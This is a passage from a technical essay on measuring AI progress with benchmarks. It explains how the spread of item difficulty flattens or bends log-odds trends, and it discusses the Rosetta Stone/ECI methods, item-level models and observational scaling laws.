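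Their results also show why the correction matters, because their formula for the variance between items does not subtract W/T. For GPT-4o on the hardest GAIA questions, the ICC was 0.428 with two runs, 0.341 with eight and 0.304 with 64. Most of the decline is the bias that the correction removes. Adding the extra noise expected with eight runs to the 64-run results gives about 0.35, close to the reported 0.341. With only two runs and no correction, an analyst would put the multiplier at 0.57 instead of 0.70. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) divides the variance in the same way, into "data variance" between questions and "prediction variance" from sampling answers, and also stresses the correction for small samples.

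### Straight lines from varied difficulty

Equal difficulty guarantees a straight line, but a straight line doesn't require equal difficulty. The clearest case replaces the logistic curve with the cumulative normal distribution, Φ, so that the chance of solving item j is Φ(θ − b_j). This is the same as saying that a model solves an item when its ability plus some normally distributed noise exceeds the item's difficulty. If the difficulties are also normally distributed, with mean μ and standard deviation s, the noise and the difficulties combine into a single normal distribution with variance 1 + s². Accuracy is then

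P = Φ((θ − μ)/√(1 + s²))

The inverse of Φ is the *probit*, just as the inverse of the logistic curve is the logit. The probit of accuracy is linear in ability, with a slope of 1 if the items are equally hard. Varied difficulty reduces the slope to 1/√(1 + s²).

The logit behaves in nearly the same way, because σ(x) is close to Φ(0.588x). Putting this approximation into the normal result, and using 0.588² = 0.346, gives a slope for the log-odds of about

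a/√(1 + 0.346a²s²)

This is the *attenuation formula* of Zeger, Liang and Albert (1988). With a = 1, the slope is 0.86 when the difficulty spread s is 1 logit, 0.65 when it is 2 and 0.49 when it is 3, so on a benchmark with a spread of 3 logits, the log-odds of accuracy rise about half as fast as ability.

Test designers have long used the formula in reverse. *Parameter Estimation* (Wright and Stone, 1999) describes PROX, a method for estimating Rasch abilities by hand. PROX multiplies the log-odds of a person's score by √(1 + w²/2.89), where w is the standard deviation of the item difficulties, then adds the average difficulty. Since 1/2.89 is 0.346, the multiplication exactly undoes the flattening. When the standard deviation is 2 logits, each logit of accuracy corresponds to 1.54 logits of ability.

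The constant is a compromise, however. Linacre (1997), in *The Normal Cumulative Distribution Function and the Logistic Ogive*, points out that the ratio between the logistic and normal scales is about 1.6 near 50% accuracy and 1.8 at 96%. He argues that the value of 1.7 behind PROX is too high unless the success rate is above about 85%, and suggests replacing 2.89 with 2.65 in practical applications where the expected success rate is over 70%. This would change the slopes only slightly, to 0.63 and 0.48 for spreads of 2 and 3 logits. No constant can be exact, because the line is not perfectly straight when difficulties are normal and the items follow logistic curves. For a spread of 2 logits, numerical integration of the exact model gives a slope of 0.61 at 50% accuracy and 0.71 at 90%.

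There is a distribution of difficulties that keeps the log-odds exactly straight. Wang and Louis devised this "bridge" distribution in 2003, and Parzen, Ghosh and colleagues (2011), in *A generalized linear mixed model for longitudinal binary data*, extended it to study heart function in children born to mothers with HIV. Each child in their model has an underlying tendency towards abnormal results, which enters the equation as item difficulty does here. The effect of a risk factor on the log-odds for one child is larger than its effect on the log-odds across all children, by a constant ratio. For a benchmark with a = 1, the slope of the line is φ, where

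s² = (π²/3)(1/φ² − 1)

This gives φ = 0.67 for a spread of 2 logits and 0.52 for a spread of 3, close to the values for normal difficulties. The bridge distribution is symmetric, with heavier tails than the normal distribution and lighter tails than the logistic. Nobody designs benchmarks to follow it, but the example proves that the log-odds of accuracy can be exactly linear in ability even when items differ widely in difficulty.

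### Accuracy as a cumulative distribution

The noise interpretation also works for logistic curves. A model solves an item when its ability exceeds the item's difficulty plus noise drawn from a logistic distribution with a standard deviation of 1.81/a. Accuracy at ability θ is therefore the probability that difficulty plus noise is less than θ, which is the cumulative distribution of difficulty smoothed by the randomness of individual attempts.

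If all the items are equally hard, the noise alone determines the shape of the accuracy curve, which is logistic because the noise is logistic. As the spread of difficulty, s, grows, the noise matters less. Once s is many times larger than 1.81/a, a model solves nearly every item below its ability and fails nearly every item above it, so accuracy is approximately the share of items with difficulty below θ. The shape of the curve then depends almost entirely on which items the benchmark's designers chose. The log-odds still rise in a straight line with θ only if the cumulative distribution of difficulty is close to a logistic curve.

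Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, develop a similar view without assuming a wide spread. They write a benchmark score as a model's success rate averaged over the benchmark's distribution of difficulty, and note that two benchmarks can weight the same improvement very differently. They recommend that designers who don't know where on the difficulty scale models will differ spread items uniformly, as a neutral default.

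If question difficulties were spread evenly over a wide range, the case for log-odds would be undermined. Each unit of ability would bring the same number of new questions within reach, so accuracy in percentage points would rise in a straight line, except near the ends of the range. Log-odds would rise 2.8 times as fast at 90% accuracy as at 50%, because a percentage point is worth 2.8 times as many logits at 90%. But 10 of the 25 benchmarks that Sun and colleagues examined differed from a uniform spread by an average of at least a tenth of the full difficulty range.

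Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) similarly assume in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that accuracy rises roughly linearly with capability unless a benchmark is far too easy or far too hard for a model. They use a logistic curve to smooth the transitions at either end, so on their reasoning the curve is a convenient approximation to a relationship that is linear in percentage points through the middle of the range.

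### A flatter line and a bent line

Varied difficulty can flatten or bend the line of log-odds against ability. The table below gives the slope of the log-odds at two levels of accuracy, calculated from the slope formula, for benchmarks with a = 1. All but the first have a difficulty spread of 2 logits.

| Distribution of difficulty | Slope at 50% accuracy | Slope at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All items equal | 1.00 | 1.00 |
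| Bridge | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Normal | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Uniform | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| Two equal groups, 4 logits apart | 0.42 | 0.90 |

With the bridge distribution, the line is flatter but still straight. Every rate measured on the benchmark is two-thirds of what it would be if all items were equally hard, so the ratio between any two rates is correct. If the log-odds rise twice as fast after some date as before it, ability does too. Flattening causes errors only when an analyst treats logits of accuracy as logits of ability, or compares rates between benchmarks with different spreads of difficulty. Two series of models could improve at the same pace but appear to improve at different rates because the items on one benchmark vary more in difficulty.

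Bending changes the ratios within a single benchmark. With two equal groups of items, one easy and one hard, a steady rise in ability adds logits about 2.1 times as fast at 90% accuracy as at 50%, because at 50% the models have already solved most of the easy group and still fail most of the hard group. With normally distributed difficulties, the ratio is about 1.2. All four of the unequal benchmarks have the same standard deviation of difficulty, so an analyst cannot judge how serious the bending is from the spread alone. The severity depends on the shape of the distribution and on which part of it the models are passing through.

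A statistical model that fits a separate slope to each benchmark can account for flattening. Ho and colleagues do this with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Their formula for a benchmark's score is σ(α(C − D)), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is a slope that they say controls the spread in difficulty of its tasks. If the attenuation formula holds, α depends on both this spread and the discrimination of individual items. A low α could mean that the items vary widely in difficulty or that each one discriminates weakly, and overall scores cannot separate the two. Ho and colleagues used overall scores because item-level results were not available for many benchmarks.

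Fitting a separate slope for each benchmark cannot correct for a curved relationship between ability and log-odds. A straight-line rise in log-odds over time doesn't rule out such a curve, because the curve can cancel out a real change in how fast ability is growing.

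## How varied difficulty distorts measured rates

Suppose a benchmark has an easy half, whose items all have a difficulty of −4 logits, and a hard half, whose items all have a difficulty of +4. Every item has a discrimination of 1. A line of models starts with an ability of 0 and gains 2 logits of ability each year. The expected scores are:

| Year | Ability | Easy half | Hard half | Whole benchmark | Points gained | Logits gained |
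|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 98.2% | 1.8% | 50.0% | | |
| 1 | 2 | 99.8% | 11.9% | 55.8% | 5.8 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 4 | >99.9% | 50.0% | 75.0% | 19.1 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 6 | >99.9% | 88.1% | 94.0% | 19.1 | 1.66 |
| 4 | 8 | >99.9% | 98.2% | 99.1% | 5.1 | 1.94 |

The models improve at a constant rate, but the yearly gain in log-odds grows from 0.23 to 1.94, which looks like an eightfold acceleration. At the start, the models solve nearly all of the easy half and almost none of the hard half, so a somewhat better model solves mostly the same items. By the fourth year, nearly all the remaining errors are on the hard half. The overall error rate is then about half the error rate on those items, and the benchmark's log-odds rise almost as fast as those for the hard half, which gain exactly 2 logits a year.

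Percentage points give a different wrong answer. They suggest a burst of progress in the middle two years, with slow years on either side.

A mixture like this can even make a slowdown look like an acceleration. If ability rose from 0 to 4 in one year and from 4 to 6 in the next, progress would halve, but the yearly gain in log-odds would rise from 1.10 to 1.66. Applying the fivefold threshold of Anterola and colleagues to this benchmark's log-odds would also raise a false alarm, because the gain in the third year is seven times the gain in the first.

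The direction of the error depends on the models' starting ability. If the same line of models had started at an ability of −8, its log-odds would have risen by 1.94 in the first year and by less in each of the next three, because the models would have solved nearly all the easy items before they could solve many of the hard ones. Over the full eight years, measured progress would slow, stall at around 50% accuracy and then speed up, although the models' actual progress had not changed.

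This example is extreme because the two groups are 8 logits apart, so a model with an even chance on an easy item has about 1 chance in 3,000 on a hard one. If the groups were only 4 logits apart, at −2 and +2, the yearly gain would rise from 1.05 to 1.99, slightly less than a twofold acceleration. Adding a third group of equal size at a difficulty of 0 to the original benchmark cuts the apparent acceleration from eightfold to just under threefold. The acceleration also appears when the groups differ in size. With 90% of the items in the easy group and 10% in the hard one, accuracy starts at 89% and the yearly gain in log-odds still grows about sevenfold.

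### Mixed difficulty in real benchmarks

Some benchmarks mix difficulties on purpose. FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, has 300 in Tiers 1 to 3 and a separate Tier 4 of especially difficult ones. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* (Lizka, 2026) gives rough scores for two systems, which seemed at the time to match two of Google's Gemini 3 models. One system solved about 40% of Tiers 1 to 3 and 20% of Tier 4, and the other solved about 60% and 5%.

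FrontierMath's Tier 4 was 1.0 logit harder than Tiers 1 to 3 for one system and 3.3 logits harder for the other. Uneven difficulty within the tiers could explain some of that discrepancy, but not why the system that did better on Tiers 1 to 3 did worse on Tier 4. If success depends on a single ability, the more able system should do at least as well on every group of problems. Luck may have played a part, since Tier 4 has far fewer problems than the other tiers, but the scores suggest that the difficulty of a FrontierMath problem depends partly on which system attempts it.

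In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) studied what makes questions difficult by having a language model rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on 18 scales. These scales include logical reasoning, several kinds of knowledge, and the amount of work required. Each runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 and above. Researchers can use the ratings, called ADeLe, to draw a histogram of demands for each benchmark.

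Many of the benchmarks had too few questions at some levels of the skill their designers meant to test, and they also required other skills. The gaps matter for log-odds because a lack of medium-difficulty questions produced the stall in the two-group example. However, the ratings are not difficulties in logits, so an analyst can't put them directly into the slope formula. A question rated 4 for logic and 0 for knowledge may be harder than a question with the ratings reversed for one model, but easier for another.

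Zhou and colleagues also explain why an average gives so little information about the mixture behind it. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, an American mathematics competition. That score alone isn't enough to estimate the model's chance of solving a particular AIME problem, even one known to be among the easiest or hardest. Repeated runs on the same questions, like those on GAIA, are more informative.

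Studies of scaling offer a more direct test, because they follow the same items across models of increasing size. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs*, trained nine language models with between 122 million and 70 billion parameters, and tried to predict the scores of the largest from the other eight. Their method had four steps:

1. Run each of the smaller models 100 times on every item and record its success rate. Each item then has a list of success rates, ordered by model size.
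2. Group items with similar lists, and set aside those that fit no group.
3. Fit a separate curve of accuracy against training compute to each group, and drop the groups whose curves are too flat or too uncertain to extend.
4. Extend the remaining curves to the largest model, and convert the predicted accuracy on these items into a prediction for the whole benchmark.

Across eight benchmarks, the predictions were off by 1.55 percentage points on average and by 2.68 at worst. Four methods that treated each benchmark as a single unit were off by 3.10 to 5.29 points on average, and their worst errors ranged from 6 to 13 points.

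Grouping by difficulty accounted for only part of this improvement. A version that grouped the items but left out the conversion in the last step had an average error of 2.24 points. The full method did worse than a single exponential curve on the question-answering benchmark TriviaQA, with an error of 1.97 points against 0.68. Its advantage was largest on AGIEval, a collection of human examinations, where its error was 1.64 points against 6.00 for the single curve. All of these comparisons concern one 70-billion-parameter model. When Xu and colleagues reused the groups to predict the performance of a model with a different architecture, the average error was 3.11 points, against 3.95 for the single curve.

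The grouping is more relevant to log-odds than the forecasts are. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of varied reasoning tasks, 34% of the items fitted no group, and only about half of the benchmark had a scaling pattern regular enough to extrapolate. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge, 4% of the items fitted no group. Benchmarks evidently differ greatly in how close their items are to being interchangeable, so no standard correction will work for all of them.

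The averaging problem also arises in Xu and colleagues' theory, which predicts a model's average loss on the correct answers. The success rate on one item is e^(−loss), but the average of e^(−loss) over many items differs from e^(−average loss), and the gap grows as the losses become more varied. Xu and colleagues grouped the items partly to keep that gap small.

*U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wu and Lo, 2024) examines why accuracy on some tests stays flat over a large range of training compute and then rises sharply. Wu and Lo divided the 14,042 questions in MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro, into ten groups by difficulty and plotted the results of 56 models. Instead of accuracy, they used a score based on the probability each model gave to the correct option. As compute increased, performance on the hardest questions got worse before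 it got better, while performance on the easiest questions improved, declined and then improved again. The two trends roughly cancelled out in the average until performance on the easy questions began its second rise, at about the point where overall accuracy started to rise sharply.

Part of this pattern probably comes from how the groups were formed. Wu and Lo measured difficulty by the results of the models below the take-off point. The smallest of these models are close to guessing on every question, so the curve for the questions on which the models below take-off did worst has to dip somewhere in that range. But there is also evidence of a real cause. One of the hardest questions asks in which direction heat does *not* flow. The smaller models gave an average probability of 29% to the option that would be right without the "not", and 18% to the correct one.

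The slope formula assumes that the chance of success on every item rises with ability. This assumption fails when an item misleads better models but not weaker ones, and the log-odds of overall accuracy can then stay flat or even fall while the models improve. The 56 models are now old, and a leading model of 2026 would handle a simple negation correctly. Newer benchmarks may have misleading items of their own, but Wu and Lo can't show how common these are.

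### The "Y-axis problem"

When designers choose a benchmark's items, they also determine, usually without meaning to, which ranges of ability take up more of the score scale. Lizka calls this the Y-axis problem. People plot scores against time to look for speed-ups, interpret slopes or extend trends, but these calculations mean little unless the scores have natural units. A typical benchmark is a "grab-bag of tasks". If many of the tasks happen to be about equally difficult, scores will rise quickly as models reach that level of difficulty and more slowly before and after.

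The argument applies to log-odds as much as to percentage points, because log-odds are calculated from the same overall score. The table below shows results on four benchmarks for the line of models from the start of this section, which have abilities of 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8.

| Difficulty of the items | Accuracy, year 0 to year 4 | Logits gained each year | Apparent trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at 4 | 1.8%, 11.9%, 50.0%, 88.1%, 98.2% | 2.00, 2.00, 2.00, 2.00 | Steady |
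| Half at −4, half at 4 | 50.0%, 55.8%, 75.0%, 94.0%, 99.1% | 0.23, 0.86, 1.66, 1.94 | Acceleration |
| Half at 4, half at 12 | 0.9%, 6.0%, 25.0%, 44.2%, 50.0% | 1.94, 1.66, 0.86, 0.23 | Slowdown |
| Half at 0, half at 8 | 25.0%, 44.2%, 50.0%, 55.8%, 75.0% | 0.86, 0.23, 0.23, 0.86 | Stall and recovery |

An analyst who saw only one of the last three rows could find a plausible explanation for it, such as "the end of scaling" for the stall or a new training method for the recovery.

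Benchmark designers can also increase the measured gain in logits by combining tasks within a single item. Zhou and colleagues describe "collages", questions that combine many small tasks and count as correct only if every part is right. If a collage contains ten additions and success on each is independent, a model that gets 90% of single additions right will complete 35% of the collages, and one that gets 95% right will complete 60%. The gain is 0.75 logits on single additions and 1.02 on collages. The difference is much larger for weaker models. An improvement from 50% to 60% on single additions is a gain of 0.41 logits, but it raises the success rate on collages from 0.1% to 0.6%, a gain of 1.83 logits. Progress therefore looks 1.4 times as fast on collages in the first example and 4.5 times as fast in the second, although the additions themselves are no harder.

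Lizka concludes that most benchmarks are good for ranking models and recording milestones, but not for measuring distances. Lizka puts more trust in measures with more natural units, such as the length of the tasks a model can complete. The conclusion about benchmarks is probably right for a single benchmark when only its overall scores are known, but it is too strong when results on individual items are published, because analysts can use these to estimate how much the scale is stretched at each level. In the two-group example, an analyst who scored the hard half separately would find log-odds of −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4, and no acceleration.

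### Comparing rates on two benchmarks

The designers' choice of items also distorts comparisons between benchmarks. Suppose AI models gain 1 logit of ability a year in both coding and mathematics. The coding items are all equally hard, while the mathematics items have a difficulty spread of 3 logits. By the attenuation formula, the log-odds rise by 1.0 a year in coding and by about 0.49 in mathematics. If both series start at 50%, accuracy after three years is 95% in coding and about 81% in mathematics. Coding seems to be advancing about twice as fast, but only because the difficulty of the mathematics items varies more.

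The same thing can happen within one subject. Researchers often replace a benchmark when models approach a perfect score. The measured rate will fall at the changeover if the replacement covers a wider range of difficulty than the original, and rise if it covers a narrower range.

Sociologists have argued about an equivalent problem for decades. They use logistic regression to estimate how much a factor raises the log-odds of an outcome, and often want to compare its effect in different groups, such as men and women. Allison warned in 1999 that these comparisons could mislead, as *Using Heterogeneous Choice Models To Compare Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups* (2009) explains. The coefficients reflect both the factor's effect and the *residual variation*, or variation from causes the model omits. If the residual variation differs between the groups, the coefficients will differ even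 when the effects are equal.

This happens because a yes-or-no outcome has no natural unit. Suppose the outcome is "yes" when an unobserved score, equal to the factor's effect plus a residual, is above zero. Doubling both the effect and the residual leaves every outcome unchanged, so the data can't determine the size of either. Logistic regression therefore assumes that the residual always has a standard deviation of 1.81. If the true standard deviation in one group is twice that, the group's coefficient will be half the factor's true effect.

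On a benchmark, ability is the factor, and differences in item difficulty are part of the residual. A wider spread of difficulty therefore lowers the coefficient, which is the flattening described by the attenuation formula.

Mood extended this warning in *Logistic Regression* (2010), pointing out that, unlike in ordinary linear regression, an omitted cause affects the coefficients even if it is unrelated to the factors in the model. Analysts therefore can't straightforwardly compare log-odds ratios across groups, samples or points in time. For AI benchmarks, the problem with comparisons over time is most obvious when maintainers add or remove questions. With a fixed set of questions, the spread of difficulty stays the same, but its effect on the slope can still change as accuracy rises.

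Some statisticians don't think the problem is so serious. Buis (2015) replied to Mood in *Logistic regression*, subtitled "Why we often can do what we think we can do". *On group comparisons with logistic regression models* calls the concerns "usually misplaced" and argues that the hidden score matters only if researchers are interested in the score itself, in which case they should find a better way to measure it.

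Both parts of this reply also apply to AI. A company that wants to know what share of its customers' requests a model can handle should test the model on a sample of those requests. The log-odds of success describe that sample correctly, and its mix of easy and hard requests is part of what the company wants to know. But claims that AI is improving faster in coding than in mathematics, or faster this year than last, are usually about ability. Measuring better for these claims means using more information than one overall score per model.

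### A separate slope for each benchmark

Other benchmarks are one source of extra information. Ho and colleagues put results from different benchmarks on a single scale by fitting the formula σ(α(C − D)) to the scores. C is a model's capability, D is a benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope that each benchmark has its own value for. Dividing a gain in log-odds by α gives the gain in capability. If the coding benchmark in the earlier example has a slope of 1 and the mathematics benchmark a slope of 0.49, yearly gains of 1.0 and 0.49 logits both become a gain of 1 unit of capability.

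The slopes come from models that took several benchmarks. When the same models gain about half as many logits on one benchmark as on another, the fit gives the first benchmark about half the slope of the second. Ho and colleagues therefore left out any model with scores on three benchmarks or fewer. They also had to choose the unit and the zero point, since doubling all the capabilities and difficulties while halving the slopes would predict identical scores. They set the slope of WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, to 1 and its difficulty to 0.

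On this scale, the best available models improved by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval: 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

Ho and colleagues checked whether the capabilities reflected performance outside the benchmarks by comparing them with METR's time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model completes at a given success rate. They fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon for about 60% of the models. When tested on the rest, the line explained most of the variation, with an R² of 0.85. A similar line based on the log-odds of accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, had an R² of 0.75. The median R² was 0.62 among the 18 single benchmarks with enough data to compare.

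This is good evidence that the joint measure is more useful than one benchmark's log-odds, but weaker evidence that the slopes have fixed the scale. Combining many tests reduces noise, so a joint measure would probably predict better even if all the slopes were equal. FrontierMath scores predicted time horizons better than the joint measure did, with an R² of 0.97, but only about ten models had both. Ho and colleagues note that high correlations are much easier to get with so few models.

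They then used the capabilities to look for an acceleration. The best fit with a single break placed the break in April 2024, when the rate rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. This was an increase by a factor of 1.95, just short of their threshold of two. They had also tried the procedure on simulated data with no acceleration, and it reported one 38% of the time on average, with a range of 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. A detection by this method alone is therefore little more than a reason to look further. The simulations varied the noise but not the shape of the benchmarks' curves, so they don't show how often mixed difficulty would cause a false alarm.

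The Rosetta Stone model corrects for flattening if its assumptions hold. One assumption is that benchmark curves have the same S-shape and differ only in position and slope. The two-group benchmark violates this because its log-odds barely move at 50% accuracy but rise at almost full speed at 99%, so no single value of α fits both. If most other benchmarks are undistorted at the time, they can keep the capability estimates from shifting, and the model will just fit the two-group benchmark badly. This only works if the distortions in different benchmarks are unrelated. Designers tend to aim new benchmarks just beyond the reach of current models, so many benchmarks could be distorted in the same way at the same time, which would appear in the estimates as a change in the rate of progress.

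The model also assumes that capability is a single number. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which involves images, while Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. An apparent change of pace could therefore come from a change in which company leads or which benchmarks get the most attention. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would also double its weight in the fit, even though the underlying answers would be the same.

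Finally, the estimates are least certain for the latest models, because they depend heavily on new benchmarks. These benchmarks have few high scores, so most of their data comes from the flat lower end of the curve. Ho and colleagues think this leads the fit to overestimate their difficulty.

#### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version of this measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Only models with at least four benchmark results receive a score. Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so in theory a gain from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150, and a steeper trend means faster progress.

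That claim depends on the assumptions above, especially the shape of the curve. If the curves of real benchmarks differ in shape, 10 points at one end of the index may not equal 10 points at the other. Epoch AI cautions that other things people care about may not be linear in ECI. For example, when the index launched, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon, so a steady rise in the index went with exponential growth in the length of tasks models could complete.

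The scores also change after publication. Each new result triggers a refit of all the models and benchmarks together, so a model's score can change even if its own results haven't. An analyst comparing this year's rate with last year's should calculate both from the same edition of the scores.

There are separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, but they probably can't show whether AI is improving faster in one field than in another, because the method scales each of them to the level of the general index. A model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall has the mathematics results expected of a model with a general score of 160. The indices therefore show a model's relative strengths, but a unit of mathematical ability is still not comparable with a unit of coding ability.

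### A separate curve for each question

Fitting a model to the individual questions deals with both bending and flattening. The analyst doesn't have to assume a shape for the benchmark's overall curve, because the difficulties and discriminations of the questions determine it. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, Epoch AI did this for mathematics by fitting the two-parameter logistic model jointly to results on individual questions from MATH Level 5, FrontierMath, a set of mock AIME exams and the MathArena website. As the reference, it used a question of median difficulty from the most widely attempted question set, with a discrimination of 1 and a difficulty of 0.

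Fits of this kind can produce absurd values when a question has few informative results. Epoch AI therefore penalised extreme parameters, and tuned the penalty so that 95% of the discriminations fell within a factor of ten of the median. Even within that range, one question's discrimination can be a hundred times another's, whereas the Rasch model assumes that all discriminations are equal.

The study used four measures: the resulting abilities, the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and an index built from the individual tasks of WeirdML V2. Epoch AI tried eight trend curves on each, ranging from a single straight line, through separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a specific date. To imitate real forecasting, Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early models, predicted the later ones, then added one more model to the early set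 and repeated the process. The main criterion was the typical error over the following six months. In mathematics, the first set of early models ended in September 2024.

The pair of lines did best overall on mathematics, the ECI and the time horizons, the three measures that accelerated. Reasoning models began with a one-off jump in performance and then improved faster. But on any one measure, several accelerating curves did nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. The conclusions held under four ways of choosing which models to include, such as only record-breaking models or only the main numbered releases of three leading companies.

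The mathematics result partly answers the objection about mixed difficulty. If the apparent acceleration had come only from models moving from a group of easy questions to a group of hard ones, fitting a separate difficulty for each question should have removed most of it. But the WeirdML index, which did not accelerate, also used results from individual tasks. WeirdML may be an exception because it gives models few attempts and no tools, and recent training has not focused on that setting. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes a break hard to detect.

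Even with item-level data, a large difficulty gap between two groups of questions is hard to measure, because only models that solve some but not all of the items in each group show how far apart the groups are. In the two-group example, a model with an ability of 4 solves half the hard items and should fail only 1 easy item in 3,000. Suppose it also fails 2% of all items for an unrelated reason, such as formatting mistakes. It will score about 98% on the easy items and 49% on the hard ones, and the groups will seem to be 3.9 logits apart instead of 8. Models that crossed the gap at a steady pace would appear to have slowed down along the way. The mathematics index joins MATH Level 5, which has been easy for leading models for some time, to the much harder FrontierMath, so the measured pace depends heavily on the questions in between.

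The item model also assumes that a question is equally difficult for every AI model. The FrontierMath scores that Lizka reported cast doubt on this, and reasoning models give a more specific reason for doubt. Zhou and colleagues used their 18 scales to estimate separate abilities for 15 language models. Abilities that depend on knowledge mostly followed model size, while reasoning models had a particular advantage in logic, quantitative reasoning, learning and abstraction, and understanding other people's minds. When a new type of model improves some abilities much more than others, questions that depend on those abilities become easier relative to the rest. A single ability score averages over this change, so how fast the score rises depends on how many questions of each kind are in the set.

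Estimating many abilities instead of one avoids this averaging. With the method of Zhou and colleagues, a model's scores also stay the same when other models are added to the comparison. But the method assumes that the levels on its rating scales are evenly spaced, so that a rise from level 2 to level 3 in logic counts as much as a rise from level 3 to level 4. This spacing depends only on the written descriptions of the levels, and a language model decides which questions belong at each level.

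Better modelling of the items can't correct for a narrow choice of subjects. The three measures that accelerated are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Companies have targeted these fields, partly because automatic checking makes them well suited to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding correct results. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are harder to check.

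## Log-odds in observational scaling analyses

To convert a gain in log-odds into a multiple of training compute, an analyst must know how many logits a tenfold increase in compute adds. Estimating that number usually requires training a series of models in the same way at different sizes, which few researchers can afford. An *observational scaling analysis* instead uses published models and relates their benchmark scores to training compute or to a general measure of capability.

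*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) gave observational scaling analysis its name and standard form. Lukas Finnveden and David Owen had already studied S-curves relating benchmark scores to compute, and Owen had pooled models from different developers. Ruan and colleagues added a way to pool models whose developers turn compute into ability at very different rates.

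### A separate line for each family

Developers often release a *family* of models, which share a design and a training method but differ in size. Within a family f, early scaling laws described a model's error E as a power law in its training compute C:

ln(E) ≈ β_f log(C) + α_f

This form suits a prediction loss, which has no upper limit. For error rates, later studies replaced the logarithm with the logit:

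logit(E) ≈ β_f log(C) + α_f

Using accuracy instead only reverses the signs of β_f and α_f.

Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model took exactly ten times as much compute to train as the 7-billion-parameter version. In data collected by Ruan and colleagues, the smaller model scored 43.8% on MMLU and the larger one 69.8%. In log-odds, that is a rise from −0.25 to 0.84, so the tenfold increase in compute added 1.09 logits.

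The coefficients differ between families, however. The largest BLOOM model used 2.3 times as much compute as Qwen1.5-7B but scored 30.9% on MMLU, compared with Qwen's 62.0%. A single line through both families would fit neither well. Fitting a separate line to each family is also limited, because most families contain only three to five models and each line applies only to one developer's way of scaling up.

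### Capability as a link between compute and scores

Ruan and colleagues put a small set of general capabilities between compute and the benchmark they want to predict. The method has four steps:

1. Collect each model's scores on several standard benchmarks. Ruan and colleagues used 77 base models (models without later instruction training) from 21 families, and tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming.
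2. Reduce the scores to a few numbers per model by *principal component analysis*. This technique finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most between models, then the weighted sum that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on.
3. Check that these components rise in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute within each family.
4. Fit a logistic curve that predicts accuracy on a further benchmark, the *target*, from the components.

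The first component, roughly a weighted average of all the benchmarks, captured nearly 80% of the variation in scores, and the first three captured about 97%. The second gave more weight to mathematics and coding, and the third mainly reflected programming. Within model families, the first component followed log compute closely, with an R² above 0.9.

If S is a model's set of component scores, the method assumes

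S ≈ θ_f log(C) + ν_f

logit(p) ≈ β·S + α

where p is accuracy on the target. The coefficients θ_f and ν_f belong to the family, while β and α are the same for every model. Substituting the first equation into the second gives back a straight line in log compute for each family, with slope β·θ_f. Families therefore differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into capability, and models from all of them can help to fit the same curve.

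This also lets researchers express capability in units of compute. Ruan and colleagues estimate how much compute a Llama 2 model would need to match a given model by solving the Llama 2 line for compute. A simplified version uses only the MMLU scores above. Qwen1.5-7B's log-odds were 0.49, which is 0.74 logits above Llama 2 7B. At 1.09 logits for each tenfold increase in compute, a Llama 2 model would need 4.8 times the compute of Llama 2 7B to reach the same score. Qwen1.5-7B actually used twice the compute of Llama 2 7B, so it was about 2.4 times as compute-efficient on this test. Correcting the scores for guessing first would change this estimate to 2.6.

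### Predicting stronger models from weaker ones

Ruan and colleagues tested the method by fitting their curves to weaker models and predicting the performance of stronger ones. By default, they fitted the curves to the 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B and tested them on the other 30. They chose targets that other researchers had found hard to predict, including four "emergent" tasks, on which models had seemed to improve suddenly at a certain size. Two of these tasks involved arithmetic, one unscrambling words and one answering questions in Persian.

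The components predicted the stronger models' scores much more accurately than training compute did. In several cases, the steep part of the curve could be located from models that scored only slightly above chance. On the arithmetic tasks, Ruan and colleagues lowered the compute limit to a quarter of its usual value because the default split left so many nearly perfect models in the fitting set that prediction would have been trivial.

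They also published their fitted curves in May 2024, before the next models came out. By September they had results for 20 newer models from eight families, including Llama 3.1 405B, and the curves predicted these well too. This is stronger evidence than the original split, because nobody could have adjusted the curves to fit models that had not yet come out. But four months is a short time, and the new models were broadly similar to the old ones.

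In another test, on *agents* (models that carry out tasks over many steps), the method predicted GPT-4's results from those of much weaker models, even though OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training compute. The test set contained only GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one benchmark and only GPT-4 on the other, so this success could partly be luck.

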